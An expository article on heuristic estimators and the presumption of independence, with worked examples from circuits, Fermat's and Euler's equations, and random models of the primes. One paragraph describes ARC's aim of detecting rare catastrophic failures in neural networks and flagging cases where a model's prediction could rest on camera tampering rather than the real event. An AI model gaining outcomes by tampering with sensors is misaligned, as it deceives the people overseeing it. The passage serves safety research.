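# Heuristic estimators and the presumption of independence

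## What is a heuristic estimator, and what does it presume?

A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess at its value. Further arguments may change the guess. Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced the idea in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) and left constructing such an algorithm as an open problem. They did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on making AI systems do what their developers intend. They wanted to make precise something scientists already do informally. Physicists estimate how fast heat spreads through a room without following each molecule, and number theorists estimate how many twin primes (primes two apart, such as 11 and 13) lie below a given bound with far less work than a proof would take.

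The expected value E[X] of a quantity X is its average over all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The covariance of X and Y is E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], which is positive when the two tend to be large together. X and Y are independent when learning the value of one doesn't change the probabilities for the other, and their covariance is then zero. A circuit is a fixed sequence of simple operations, called gates, that turns input bits into an output bit. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise.

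Computing E[XY] exactly requires knowing how X and Y are related, which often nobody can work out. Under the presumption of independence, the default estimate of E[XY] is E[X]E[Y], which treats the covariance as zero. This estimate stands until someone finds an argument that X and Y are related. For two events A and B, the same rule gives P(A) × P(B) as the estimated probability that both occur.

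### A circuit with a shared input

Take three fair random bits z1, z2 and z3, each equal to 1 with probability 1/2, and the circuit

C = (z1 AND z2) AND (z1 AND z3).

The simplest procedure that Christiano and colleagues describe for circuits estimates how often C outputs 1 by going through the gates in order and treating each gate's two inputs as independent. An AND gate therefore gets the product of its inputs' probabilities. Each inner gate gets 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the outer gate gets 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16.

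The true answer is 1/8, because C outputs 1 only when all three bits are 1, and that is one of eight equally likely inputs. The trouble is z1, which feeds both inner gates and makes them tend to agree. Their covariance is 1/8 − 1/16 = 1/16, exactly the amount by which the default falls short. (The figure 1/16 is the right answer for a different circuit, in which the second inner gate reads a fresh bit z4 in place of z1.)

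Now suppose someone supplies the argument that both inner gates read z1. The natural response is to condition on z1, treating its two values as separate cases. If z1 is 0, both inner gates output 0 and so does C. If z1 is 1, the inner gates reduce to z2 and z3. Nothing further links those two, so we again presume independence and get 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Weighting the cases equally gives 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. The revised estimate still relies on a presumption of independence, but it now presumes that the two gates are independent given z1 rather than independent outright.

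A shared input can also make the default estimate too high. In a similar circuit that Christiano and colleagues work through, two AND gates with a common input feed an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. The gate-by-gate estimate of the probability that the XOR gate outputs 1 is 30/64, but the true probability is 2/8, because the common input makes the AND gates agree more often than they would if they were independent.

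### Comparison with a proof verifier

A proof verifier is a program that checks whether a purported proof establishes a formal statement. It returns "true", "false" or, if it has received no valid proof either way, a question mark. Given the statement "C outputs 1 with probability at least 1/10" and no proof, it returns a question mark, and adding suggestive but incomplete arguments does not change the result. A heuristic estimator, by contrast, always returns a number. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) write G(Y | Π) for its estimate of the expression Y given the set of arguments Π. If Y is the probability that C outputs 1, and π is the observation that z1 feeds both inner gates, then G(Y | no arguments) = 1/16 and G(Y | π) = 1/8.

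Neither program searches for arguments of its own. The estimator only incorporates the arguments it receives, so its answer is no more sophisticated than they are. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, says that the estimator should be simple and universal, and that the arguments should contain everything specific to a particular expression. Processing those arguments should be quick, though finding good ones may be very hard.

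A heuristic estimator differs from a proof verifier in two ways. A verifier needs only one valid proof to settle a question, but an estimator has to accept a set of arguments, because some may be reasons to raise the estimate and others reasons to lower it. Also, a sound proof system never accepts a proof of a false statement. An estimator has no comparable guarantee, since a reasonable argument can still leave the estimate far from the truth.

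Y does not have to be random. The 2024 paper gives the example of the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. This sum is a definite number, but someone who has not calculated any of the roots would treat each digit as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, with an average of 4.5, and estimate the sum as 20 × 4.5 = 90. Learning that the sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. Learning that the digit for √102 is 4 brings it back to 90, and once all twenty digits are known, the estimate is the true sum, 78. The initial estimate of 90 was a subjective expectation, an average relative to a state of knowledge. Christiano and colleagues replaced the earlier symbol Ẽ with G because such estimates resemble ordinary expected values but are not the same.

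This reading also explains why 1/16 is a reasonable best guess in the circuit example, even though it cannot be the true probability, which must be a multiple of 1/8 because there are eight equally likely inputs. Similarly, 4.5 is a reasonable guess at an unknown digit.

The bare definition allows some very poor estimators. Christiano and colleagues describe one that accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds and returns the midpoint. If two bits A and B have complicated, apparently unrelated definitions, the only provable bounds on the product AB may be 0 and 1, so the estimate would be 1/2. Treating A and B as independent fair coin flips gives 1/4. The midpoint rule lacks the presumption of independence and several other properties one would want in a reasonable estimator.

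### Chance and defeasibility

An estimate of 1/16 for C can miss by chance or because it leaves out a relevant argument. Over 16 random inputs, the estimate predicts a single 1 on average, but even if 1/16 were exactly right, no 1 would appear about 36% of the time. Chance matters less over longer runs. Over 1,600 inputs, the estimate predicts 100 ones, give or take about 10, but the real circuit will produce around 200, too many to explain by chance. The estimate was defeasible, meaning that a further argument could overturn it, and the link through z1 does.

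A result can be due to chance in this sense even if nothing random produced it. The sum of twenty unrelated digits would average 90, with a standard deviation of about 13, so the true sum of 78 needs no explanation. A sum of 20 would need one, and would be a reason to look for a pattern in the square roots.

The probabilities a heuristic argument produces measure only the role of chance given the structure noticed so far, and don't account for structure that nobody has noticed. Christiano and colleagues give an example. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 1 is prime" as independent, we conclude with probability 1 that there are infinitely many such pairs. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only pair. For this reason, they do not require the estimates to be calibrated (so that, for instance, claims given 90% turn out true nine times in ten). A reader who treats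 these probabilities as ordinary confidence levels will be overconfident.

### Deductive and inductive estimation

An easier way to estimate how often C outputs 1 is to run it on 1,000 random inputs and count. About 125 will produce a 1, so this sampling (or Monte Carlo) estimate is near 1/8. It requires no argument about z1, and overlooked correlations between gates can't bias it. Christiano and colleagues concede that sampling is often the more convincing evidence for this reason.

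They object that the count does not show why the circuit behaves as it does. From the argument about z1, we can work out that the probability would drop to 1/16 if the second inner gate read a fresh bit, but we cannot work this out from the thousand outputs alone. Sampling would work just as well on an obfuscated circuit, which computes the same function through wiring that nobody can understand, so it can hardly be using information about the wiring.

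Wu informally defines deductive reasoning as appealing directly to the structure of an expression to infer its other properties, and inductive reasoning as observing a property in a small set of cases and extending it to a larger class. We can picture a logical order in which the circuit's definition determines certain structural facts, and those facts determine the output on each input. Deduction follows that order. Someone who samples instead starts with the outputs, infers that something earlier in the order must be responsible for any bias in them, and predicts the unseen outputs accordingly, without identifying the cause.

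Requiring a heuristic estimator to be deterministic is not enough to rule out sampling. Theorists strongly believe that there are pseudorandom functions, deterministic functions whose outputs no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. An estimator could use such a function f to run the circuit on f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on, and average the results. This procedure involves no randomness, but it should converge on the same answer as ordinary sampling, and it explains just as little.

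A deductive estimator can also use randomness. In an overview of its research, ARC gives the example of estimating the average score of the whole numbers up to 2^30, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The deductive estimate starts at 0 because the default presumption is that the scores balance and are unrelated to one another. Suppose m of the numbers are then chosen at random and their scores calculated. A sampler divides the sum of these scores by m, while a deductive estimator divides it by 2^30, because each calculated score replaces only its own term in the average. Both methods use random choice, but only the sampler assumes that the unexamined numbers resemble the examined ones.

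The deductive rule can give estimates that seem unreasonable. Wu considers an unknown circuit with n input bits, whose average output is initially estimated at 1/2. If we then learn that the circuit outputs 1 on 100 particular inputs, the deductive estimate rises only to 1/2 + 50/2^n, which is almost no change when n is large. This would be a bad way to bet, and Christiano and colleagues do not recommend it. They expect realistic reasoning to combine deductive and inductive reasoning. They study the deductive part separately because researchers have done less to formalise it, because it looks simpler than reasoning under uncertainty in general, and because it may bear on the question of why a statement is true.

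No one has formally defined the distinction, which is a problem because the basic definition above counts a sampler as a heuristic estimator. ARC now prefers the word "mechanistic" but says it has no clear definition of that either. Its working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Even a purely deductive calculation can explain very little. Checking all eight inputs of C proves that the answer is 1/8 without singling out z1. Christiano and colleagues count such exhaustive checks as valid but bad explanations, and tentatively suggest grading an explanation by how probable it makes the fact, with a penalty for length.

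### Where the problem comes from

Mathematicians used arguments of this sort long before anyone tried to formalise them. In 2012, a few weeks after Shinichi Mochizuki released a claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, Terence Tao set out the principle these arguments share in a blog post, *The probabilistic heuristic justification of the ABC conjecture*. Tao thought it too early to judge the proof and instead explained why one would expect the conjecture to be true.

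The abc conjecture concerns whole numbers a + b = c with no common factor. Let rad(n) be the product of the distinct primes that divide n. Roughly, the conjecture states that c cannot be much larger than rad(abc). To look for counterexamples with c of about size N, suppose rad(a), rad(b) and rad(c) are at most N^α, N^β and N^γ, where α + β + γ is less than 1. There are about N^(α+β+γ) choices for the three radicals, and each radical belongs to relatively few numbers up to N. If we treat c as independent of a + b, the two are equal with probability about 1/N. The expected number of counterexamples at this size is therefore about N^(α+β+γ−1). The sum of this over N = 2, 4, 8 and so on is finite, so we expect only finitely many counterexamples.

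Tao stated two rules behind such reasoning. The basic heuristic is that events with no obvious reason to be strongly correlated should behave as if they were independent. The advanced heuristic is that events with some obvious correlation, but no further suspected one, should behave as if they were independent after conditioning on whatever causes the correlation. For the circuit C, the basic heuristic gives 1/16, and the advanced heuristic gives 1/8 when z1 is taken as the cause.

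Tao also said the method's weak point is that someone has to judge, subjectively and case by case, what counts as an "obvious reason". The lecture slides *Heuristics in Arithmetic and randomness* (2023) call the method "more hubristic than heuristic" because it assumes that one already knows all the relevant structure. Christiano and colleagues kept Tao's rules and asked whether an algorithm could apply them, accepting the arguments that mathematicians find compelling without also accepting spurious arguments for false conclusions.

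ARC wants such an algorithm for neural networks. Developers judge a network mainly by running it on examples, but a test on n random inputs provides almost no information about failures much rarer than one in n. An estimator that worked from the network's internal computation could estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure that no test had produced. ARC also hopes to distinguish between different reasons for the same output. For example, a model might predict that a camera will show a smiling face because it predicts a smiling person in the room, or because it predicts that someone will tamper with the camera. An explanation of the first case would not account for the second, and ARC proposes to flag inputs on which the usual explanation fails. Large networks may have no human-readable explanation, and formal proofs about them seem infeasible, but a heuristic argument doesn't have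 to be readable or certain. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who has returned to lead the organisation, estimates that it has about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete.

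## Why take independence as the default, and how is it revised?

Suppose two events A and B each have probability 0.9. The probability that both occur is between 0.8, if A and B never fail together, and 0.9, if they always do. The presumption of independence gives 0.81. Mathematicians seem to find this sort of guess natural. Barry Mazur's *Is it plausible* (2023) lists reasoning from randomness, alongside reasoning from consequence and from analogy, among the ways of judging whether a mathematical claim is plausible. But Mazur is describing these ways of reasoning, not recommending them, so the guess still needs a justification.

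### Symmetry, entropy and typical pairs

Christiano and colleagues briefly defend the default by arguing that if we are committed to making some guess, and have no reason to expect either a positive or a negative correlation, then zero seems almost inevitable. As stated, the argument doesn't justify choosing zero. In the example above, the covariance can range from −0.01 to +0.09, and someone with no opinion about its sign might just as well choose the middle of that range, which gives a probability of 0.85.

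A fuller symmetry argument does single out zero. Suppose A holds in nine out of ten equally likely cases, and nothing we know connects any of the ten with B. Swapping two of the cases leaves our information unchanged, so we should assign the same probability, P(B)/10, to B occurring together with each case. Adding up the nine cases in which A holds gives P(A and B) = 0.9 × P(B) = P(A) × P(B). This argument requires us to treat the ten cases as interchangeable, and someone who divided up the possibilities differently might get another answer.

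Another argument uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain the outcome of a distribution is. A distribution with probabilities p has entropy H = −Σ p log p. Suppose we know the separate distributions of X and Y (their marginals), p(x) and q(y), but not their joint distribution r(x, y). Of all the joint distributions with these marginals, the product p(x)q(y) has the greatest entropy. The proof is short. Because r has marginals p and q, the entropy of the product equals −Σ r log(pq), and so

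H(pq) − H(r) = −Σ r log(pq/r),

where the sum runs over the pairs (x, y) with r > 0. For every positive number t, log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Therefore Σ r log(pq/r) ≤ Σ (pq − r) ≤ 1 − 1 = 0. The difference in entropy is never negative, and it is zero only if r = pq everywhere.

Any other joint distribution is thus more definite than the product, although the marginals give us no reason for this. This is a good argument for anyone who already accepts that a best guess should maximise entropy. Shore and Johnson derived the maximum-entropy rule from axioms in 1980, but Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, point out that one of those axioms already implies a default of independence, so using the derivation to defend that default would be circular. Uffink (1997), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*,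 disputes the related claim that consistency alone singles out the rule.

A third argument is that most pairs of large random objects are nearly uncorrelated. Suppose 900,000 of a million objects have property A, and 900,000 are chosen at random to have property B. On average 810,000 objects will have both, with a standard deviation of only 90. Guessing independence is therefore nearly right for almost every choice of B, and the relative error shrinks as the set grows. The number of ways to arrange a long run of outcomes also grows exponentially with the entropy of their joint frequencies, so arrangements close to independence vastly outnumber the others.

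Mathematicians, however, ask about sets with short definitions rather than random ones. Such sets are a tiny minority of all sets, and they are often related to each other. For example, the even and odd numbers up to a million have no members in common, whereas two random halves of the same range would share about 250,000. We can use what is true of typical pairs as a first guess about sets with short definitions, but only until we notice a way in which they are not typical.

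### Which variables count as basic?

The main objection to the default is that it depends on which variables we start from. Let A and B each have probability 0.9, and let C be the statement "exactly one of A and B is true". If we presume that A and B are independent, then P(C) = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. B and C are both true when B is true and A is false, which has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. But if we presume instead that B and C are independent, that probability is 0.9 × 0.18 = 0.162, so the two presumptions contradict each other. A is also not logically more basic than C. A is true when exactly one of B and C is true, so we could equally well have started from B and C and defined A in terms of them.

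The principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when we have no reason to favour one, has long had the same problem. Halpern and Koller give the example of an object we know nothing about. If "colourful" is the only term in our vocabulary, the probability that the object is colourful is 1/2. If we instead have the terms "red", "blue" and "green", and "colourful" means at least one of these, then seven of the eight combinations are colourful and the probability is 7/8. In their other example, we know that half of all birds fly. Maximising entropy gives a probability of 1/2 that something is a bird if the basic terms are "bird" and "fly", but 2/3 if they are "bird" and "flying bird". *Measure Selection* (2013) calls such methods representation dependent, meaning that their results vary with the choice of language even though the content stays the same. Schramm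 and Greiner, in *Foundations*, treat maximum entropy as an extension of the principles of indifference and independence, which helps explain why the entropy argument shares their weakness.

Halpern and Koller also prove that no cleverer rule would avoid the problem. They call a translation from one vocabulary into another faithful if it neither adds nor removes logical implications, as when A and B are replaced by C and B. An inference rule is representation independent if it gives the same answers after every faithful translation. The second property they consider is a very weak default: if everything we know concerns one set of variables, the rule should treat statements about those variables as independent of statements about an entirely separate set. They show that no rule can have both properties, under a mild condition on the inputs it accepts. Any rule that presumes independence must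 therefore depend to some extent on the choice of variables.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because a heuristic estimator can accept an argument that relates C to A and B. Since A and B are equally probable, "A without B" is as probable as "B without A". B is therefore true in exactly half of the cases where C is true, whatever the correlation between A and B. B and C could be independent only if C never happened. Given this argument, the estimator drops the presumption that B and C are independent, keeps the presumption that A and B are, and estimates 0.09.

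The conflict exists even before anyone supplies the argument. The earlier circuit, (z1 AND z2) AND (z1 AND z3), had a default estimate of 1/16, but z1 AND (z2 AND z3), which computes the same function, has a default estimate of 1/8. A proof that the two circuits are equivalent should make the estimates agree, but it doesn't determine which should change, so an estimator needs a rule for choosing which presumption to give up. The wiring of a circuit helps because it shows which quantities are computed from which others, whereas a bare list of propositions does not. Halpern and Koller similarly conclude that the choice of language carries information, and they construct rules that presume independence but are unaffected by a limited class of translations. Such a rule might let us replace "colourful" with "red, blue or green", but not "red" with "sparrow".

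### Revising an estimate: Fermat's equation with exponent 4

Fermat's last theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, so we can compare a heuristic estimate with the right answer. Christiano and colleagues use the theorem to show how an estimate changes as we consider more arguments.

Take n = 4 and let a be at least as large as b. Then a⁴ + b⁴ is greater than a⁴ and at most 2a⁴. This interval contains a⁴ whole numbers. Exactly a of them have the form a⁴ + b⁴, one for each b from 1 to a. The interval also contains about 0.19a fourth powers, because c has to lie between a and 1.19a (the fourth root of 2 is about 1.19). If the two properties are independent, a number in the interval has both with probability

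(a/a⁴) × (0.19a/a⁴).

Multiplying by the a⁴ numbers in the interval gives about 0.19/a² expected solutions for each a.

For small a, we have to round the number of fourth powers in the interval down to a whole number. The interval contains none until a = 6, when it contains one, and the expected number of solutions is then 1/6³, or about 0.5%. Adding up the contributions from every a gives a 2.8% chance that the equation has any solution. This calculation presumes independence between the two properties, between different numbers in the same interval, and between different values of a. The same method gives 0.14% for exponent 5 and 0.005% for all higher exponents combined.

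We can check directly whether a = 6 gives a solution. The only fourth power in the interval is 7⁴ = 2401. Subtracting 6⁴ = 1296 leaves 1105, which is not a fourth power because it lies between 5⁴ = 625 and 6⁴. Ruling out this case lowers the estimate from 2.8% to 2.3%. We had given this result a probability of 99.5% in advance, so it needs no deeper explanation. Further checks quickly reduce the estimate, because values of a above some bound M contribute only about 0.19/M in total. Finding no solution for a up to about 2,000 would leave less than a 0.01% chance that one exists.

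Suppose we have checked only a = 6. If a, b and c form a solution, multiplying all three by the same whole number gives another, so solutions for different values of a are positively correlated. For a given expected number of solutions, this makes it less likely that there are any, because the solutions are grouped into families of multiples. We only need to look for the smallest member of each family, in which a and b have no common factor. The probability that two random whole numbers have no common factor is 6/π², or about 0.61, so the estimate falls from 2.3% to 1.4%.

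The calculation so far treats numbers of the form a⁴ + b⁴ as if they were spread evenly over the interval. They are denser near the bottom, because small values of b add very little to a⁴ and because fourth powers are themselves somewhat denser there. We can correct for this by cutting the interval into short pieces and presuming independence only within each piece. This raises the expected number of solutions by about 18%, and the estimate from 1.4% to 1.7%.

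**Remainders modulo 5.** Every fourth power leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5. If 5 divides a, it doesn't divide b, so a⁴ + b⁴ leaves remainder 1. The candidates for c⁴ then leave remainder 1 too, instead of being spread over the remainders 1 to 4, which makes a match four times as likely. If 5 does not divide a, then a⁴ + b⁴ leaves remainder 2 in four cases out of five, and no fourth power does. This makes a match only 4/5 as likely as before. After the correction for common factors, the two possibilities have weights of 1/6 and 5/6, and the combined effect is

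1/6 × 4 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 4/3.

The estimate rises from 1.7% to 2.2%.

Other divisors lead to similar corrections, some raising the estimate and others lowering it. Like conditioning on z1 in the circuit, each correction narrows the presumption of independence, in this case to numbers with the same remainder. None of them changes the conclusion that a solution is unlikely, but someone who mentioned only the corrections that lower the estimate could make a solution seem less likely than it is.

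### Exponent 3 and Euler's conjecture

For general n, the expected number of solutions is roughly a constant times the sum of 1/aⁿ⁻² over all a. This sum is finite when n is greater than 3. When n = 3, it is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which grows without limit, but very slowly. The equation a³ + b³ = c³ has no solutions, but this estimate would lead us to expect infinitely many, with about one for a and b up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million.

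Erdős and Ulam (1971), in *Some Probabilistic Remarks on Fermat's Last Theorem*, made this prediction precise by replacing the powers with random sequences. They include each whole number m with a probability proportional to m^(1/α − 1), so the k-th member of the sequence is roughly proportional to k^α. Setting α = 3 gives sequences about as dense as the cubes. They then count the sums in which two members of a sequence add up to a third. The expected number of such sums is finite if α is greater than 3. If α = 3, the expected number up to x grows like log x. The variance grows no faster than log x, so the typical deviation is at most about the square root of log x, and the actual number stays close to the expected one. With probability 1, a random sequence as dense as the cubes has infinitely many such sums. The cubes have none, so they belong to the exceptional set, which has probability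 0.

A search up to a million would not have been enough to reveal this. With three solutions expected, there is about a 5% chance of finding none, so an empty search is suspicious but not decisive. A more serious reason for doubt is an algebraic identity. If a³ + b³ = c³, then

(a⁹ + 6a⁶b³ + 3a³b⁶ − b⁹)³ + (−a⁹ + 3a⁶b³ + 6a³b⁶ + b⁹)³ = (3abc(a⁶ + a³b³ + b⁶))³.

One solution would generate another, much larger one, which would generate a third, and so on. This connects solutions far more strongly than common factors do. Christiano and colleagues add that a more careful analysis shows every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimated probability drops from 1 to 0. Mathematicians found this argument centuries before the full proof of Fermat's last theorem, though it is much harder to notice than a common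 factor.

In *The probabilistic heuristic justification of the ABC conjecture*, Tao explains that x³ + y³ = z³ defines an elliptic curve. Such curves have a group law, a rule for combining known solutions to produce new ones, which also lets mathematicians work back from large solutions to small ones. The heuristic's prediction of slow growth is reasonable for a typical cubic equation of this kind, but the solutions are distributed very unequally. Some of these equations have infinitely many solutions and account for most of the total, while others, including Fermat's, have only finitely many.

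Christiano and colleagues regard this failure as unusual. When the basic heuristic predicts a small number of solutions, they say, it is typically correct. Their example is Euler's conjecture that no three positive fourth powers add up to a fourth power:

A⁴ + B⁴ + C⁴ = D⁴.

Erdős and Ulam's method extends to this case. With three terms on the left, the borderline is α = 4 rather than α = 3, so sequences as dense as the fourth powers should again have infinitely many solutions, very thinly spread. Their paper noted that the conjecture was still open for fourth powers, and that for every exponent there might be only finitely many counterexamples. It did not claim that the fourth powers themselves have infinitely many solutions.

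The evidence from searches favoured Euler's conjecture. According to MathWorld, Ward showed in 1948 that there was no solution with D up to 10,000, and Lander and colleagues extended this to 220,000 in 1967. But these results gave little reason to abandon the heuristic. A calculation like the one for Fermat's equation gives roughly 0.1 × ln D expected solutions, or only about 1.2 for D up to 220,000, so the probability of finding none would be about 30%. Someone reasoning inductively might still have grown more confident in the conjecture with each empty search.

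Noam Elkies published a counterexample in 1988 and showed that there are infinitely many. His first was

2682440⁴ + 15365639⁴ + 18796760⁴ = 20615673⁴.

Roger Frye then found the smallest one:

95800⁴ + 217519⁴ + 414560⁴ = 422481⁴.

Its value of D is less than twice the limit of the 1967 search. The heuristic was right and Euler's conjecture was false.

It is less clear that the heuristic was right for the right reason. As *Elliptic curves and integral solutions to A^4+B^4+C^4=D^4* explains, the first counterexamples came from reducing the problem to finding rational points on elliptic curves. Elkies's infinite supply of solutions therefore comes from the kind of structure that the heuristic ignores, and that ruled out solutions for the cubes. Euler had made the same conjecture for higher powers, and there the first counterexample came from a direct computer search. In 1966 Lander and Parkin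 found that

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

Such solutions do seem to be rare. *Euler's sum of powers conjecture* lists only four for fifth powers, not counting multiples, the latest from 2026.

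## How well does it work to treat the primes as random?

Fermat's and Euler's equations each provide one test of the presumption of independence. The primes provide many more, because the same reasoning predicts how often almost any pattern of primes should occur, and we can count how often it does. Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's list of about a hundred unsolved problems in number theory. They estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures, and that about 30% follow from one random model of the primes. They warn against taking these figures too seriously, because they could not rule out bias in their own judgement. The figures also measure how widely the method applies, not how often it is right.

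### Cramér's model

Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime. This is the prime number theorem, which Hadamard and de la Vallée Poussin proved in 1896. In 1936 Harald Cramér turned it into a random model. *The distribution of maximal prime gaps in Cramer's probabilistic model of primes* (2014) quotes his description, in which each whole number n from 3 upwards has an urn, and a ball drawn from that urn is white with probability 1/ln n. We draw one ball from each urn, independently, and the numbers with white balls stand in for the primes.

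The model takes its average density from the theorem, so it is bound to get the rough number of primes right. The expected count up to x is close to the integral of dt/ln t from 2 to x. For x = 10⁸, the integral is about 5,762,208, and the true count is 5,761,455.

The size of the error is a better test. In the model, for any ε > 0, the count stays within about x^(1/2+ε) of the integral with probability 1. *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models* (Banks, Ford and Tao, 2019) points out that the same statement about the actual primes is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + ... extended to complex numbers s. Each of the function's relevant zeros adds a wave to the difference between the prime count and the integral, and the wave's height grows roughly like x^β, where β is the zero's real part. The hypothesis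 is that all these zeros have real part 1/2. It was proved in November 2026, so the primes do behave as the model predicts on this point.

### Twin primes

In Cramér's model, n and n + 2 are both "prime" with probability about 1/ln² n. This gives roughly N/ln² N twin prime pairs up to N. Integrating 1/ln² t from 2 to N is more accurate, because the density falls as n grows. For N = 10⁶, the simple formula gives 5,239 pairs and the integral gives 6,247. The true number is 8,169.

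Chance can't explain the difference. The standard deviation of a count of many unlikely, independent events is close to the square root of the count's expected value. Here the standard deviation is about 79, so the model is off by 24 standard deviations. The model leaves out the effect of small divisors. Every prime above 2 is odd, so if x is such a prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime.

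We can make this correction for one prime p at a time. If the divisibility of x and of x + 2 by p were independent, p would divide neither with probability (1 − 1/p)². In fact p divides x when x leaves remainder 0, and divides x + 2 when x leaves remainder p − 2. For odd p these are two different remainders, so p divides neither number with probability 1 − 2/p. The estimate therefore needs the factor

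(1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)².

The factor is 3/4 for p = 3, 15/16 for p = 5 and 35/36 for p = 7. For p = 2 the two remainders coincide, so the probability is 1/2 instead of the 1/4 that independence gives, which makes the factor 2. The factors for 2, 3, 5 and 7 multiply to 1.367, and the product over all primes is 1.3203. Multiplying them presumes that different primes act independently. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood conjectured in 1923 that no further correction is needed in the limit.

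| N | Independent model | With the correction | Twin prime pairs up to N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 6,247 | 8,248 | 8,169 |
| 10⁸ | 333,530 | 440,368 | 440,312 |

The corrected estimates miss by 79 and 56. By the square-root rule, chance alone would produce errors of about 91 and 664.

The same formula works for any pattern of primes if we replace the 2 in 1 − 2/p with the number of different remainders the pattern's members leave on division by p, and the exponent 2 with the number of members. For x and x + 1, the members leave both possible remainders on division by 2, so the factor for p = 2 is (1 − 2/2)/(1/4) = 0. This removes the infinitely many consecutive pairs that independence alone predicts. For x and x + 6, the factor for p = 3 rises from 3/4 to 3/2, because both numbers leave the same remainder. Primes that differ by 6 should therefore be about twice as common as twin primes.

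### A hidden error in the density

The density 1/ln x also has a heuristic derivation. A number x is prime if no smaller prime divides it, and a prime p divides a random number with probability 1/p. If we presume that these events are independent, the density of primes near x is

d(x) = the product of (1 − 1/p) over all primes p below x.

Christiano and colleagues note that solving this for d gives about 1/ln x. Moving from x to x + dx brings in d(x)dx new primes, each of which multiplies the product by 1 − 1/x, so d′(x) = −d(x)²/x. Then 1/d(x) increases at the rate 1/x, so it equals ln x plus a constant. Primes this dense would sieve out just enough larger numbers to keep the density at 1/ln x.

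But the product gives the wrong answer when we use the actual primes. Franz Mertens proved in 1874 that the product over the primes up to x is close to e^(−γ)/ln x, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant and e^(−γ) ≈ 0.56. Near a million, the product is about 4.1%, while about 7.2% of numbers are prime.

The two results are compatible because a density of 1/ln x determines only the proportional rate at which the product falls. Any product of the form K/ln x falls at that rate, and K depends on the small primes. The self-consistent solution needs K = 1, but the actual primes have K ≈ 0.56. If divisibility were independent, a product this low would make the next primes scarcer than they actually are, and K would drift back towards 1 over a long enough range.

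Independence fails worst for the large divisors. A composite number x always has a prime factor no larger than √x, so if no prime up to √x divides x, no prime between √x and x can. The calculation still treats each of those larger primes as another chance for x to be composite, which halves the estimate. If we stop at √x, the product becomes 2e^(−γ)/ln x, or 1.12/ln x. This valid correction moves the estimate from 44% too low to 12% too high. The remaining error arises because divisibility by several primes is exactly independent only over a range as long as their product, and the product of all the primes up to √x is vastly larger than x.

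Hardy and Littlewood knew of this problem. Banks and colleagues quote them complaining that stopping at √n instead of n changes the answer by a factor of two, and remarking that "Probability is not a notion of pure mathematics, but of philosophy or physics." George Pólya later suggested stopping at x^0.56, where the exponent is e^(−γ). This is simply the cutoff that produces the known answer, 1/ln x.

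The twin prime correction largely avoids the difficulty because it is a ratio. For each prime p, it compares the chance that p divides neither n nor n + 2 with the square of the chance that p does not divide n. For odd p, this ratio differs from 1 by only 1/(p − 1)². All the primes above 1,000 together change the correction by less than 0.02%, so it hardly matters where we stop beyond that point. The prime number theorem then gives the overall density.

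### Short intervals and the largest gaps

In Cramér's model, a stretch of y numbers near x contains no primes with probability (1 − 1/ln x)^y, or about e^(−y/ln x). Such a stretch could start at about x places, so the expected number of empty stretches falls below 1 once y passes ln² x. The largest gap between primes up to x should therefore be about ln² x.

This prediction, like the first twin prime estimate, ignores small divisors. Let Q be the product of the primes up to a bound somewhat below ln x. A number kQ + j shares a factor with Q exactly when j does. Stretches of equal length that begin at multiples of Q therefore all contain the same number of numbers that could be prime, and this count may differ from the average.

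Helmut Maier used this in 1985 to prove that Cramér's model is wrong about short intervals. He showed that for any fixed A above 1, however far out we go, some intervals from x to x + (ln x)^A contain at least a fixed percentage more primes than expected, and others at least a fixed percentage fewer. In the model, with probability 1, the number of primes divided by the expected number tends to 1 for intervals much longer than ln² x. The model therefore fails for intervals of length ln³ x, for example, which should contain about ln² x primes each. Failures like this are rare. Atle Selberg showed, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that almost all intervals much longer than ln² x contain close to the expected number.

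Andrew Granville repaired the model in 1995 by first discarding every number that shares a factor with Q, then drawing from the rest with a higher probability to keep the density right. This makes the largest gaps longer. In a stretch of length y ≈ ln² x that starts at a multiple of Q, the candidates are the offsets j with no small prime factor. Since the bound is close to √y, these are mostly primes, and there are about y/ln y of them. A stretch with a typical starting point has about 1.12 y/ln y candidates, where 1.12 is 2e^(−γ), the same error that sieving up to the square root produced above. Stretches that start at a multiple of Q have fewer candidates, so they are more likely to be empty, and the largest gaps in Granville's model reach at least 1.12 ln² x.

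The prime gaps computed so far do not favour either constant. Up to 10¹⁸, the largest gap relative to ln² x, the gap of 1,132 after the prime 1,693,182,318,746,371, is only 0.92 ln² x.

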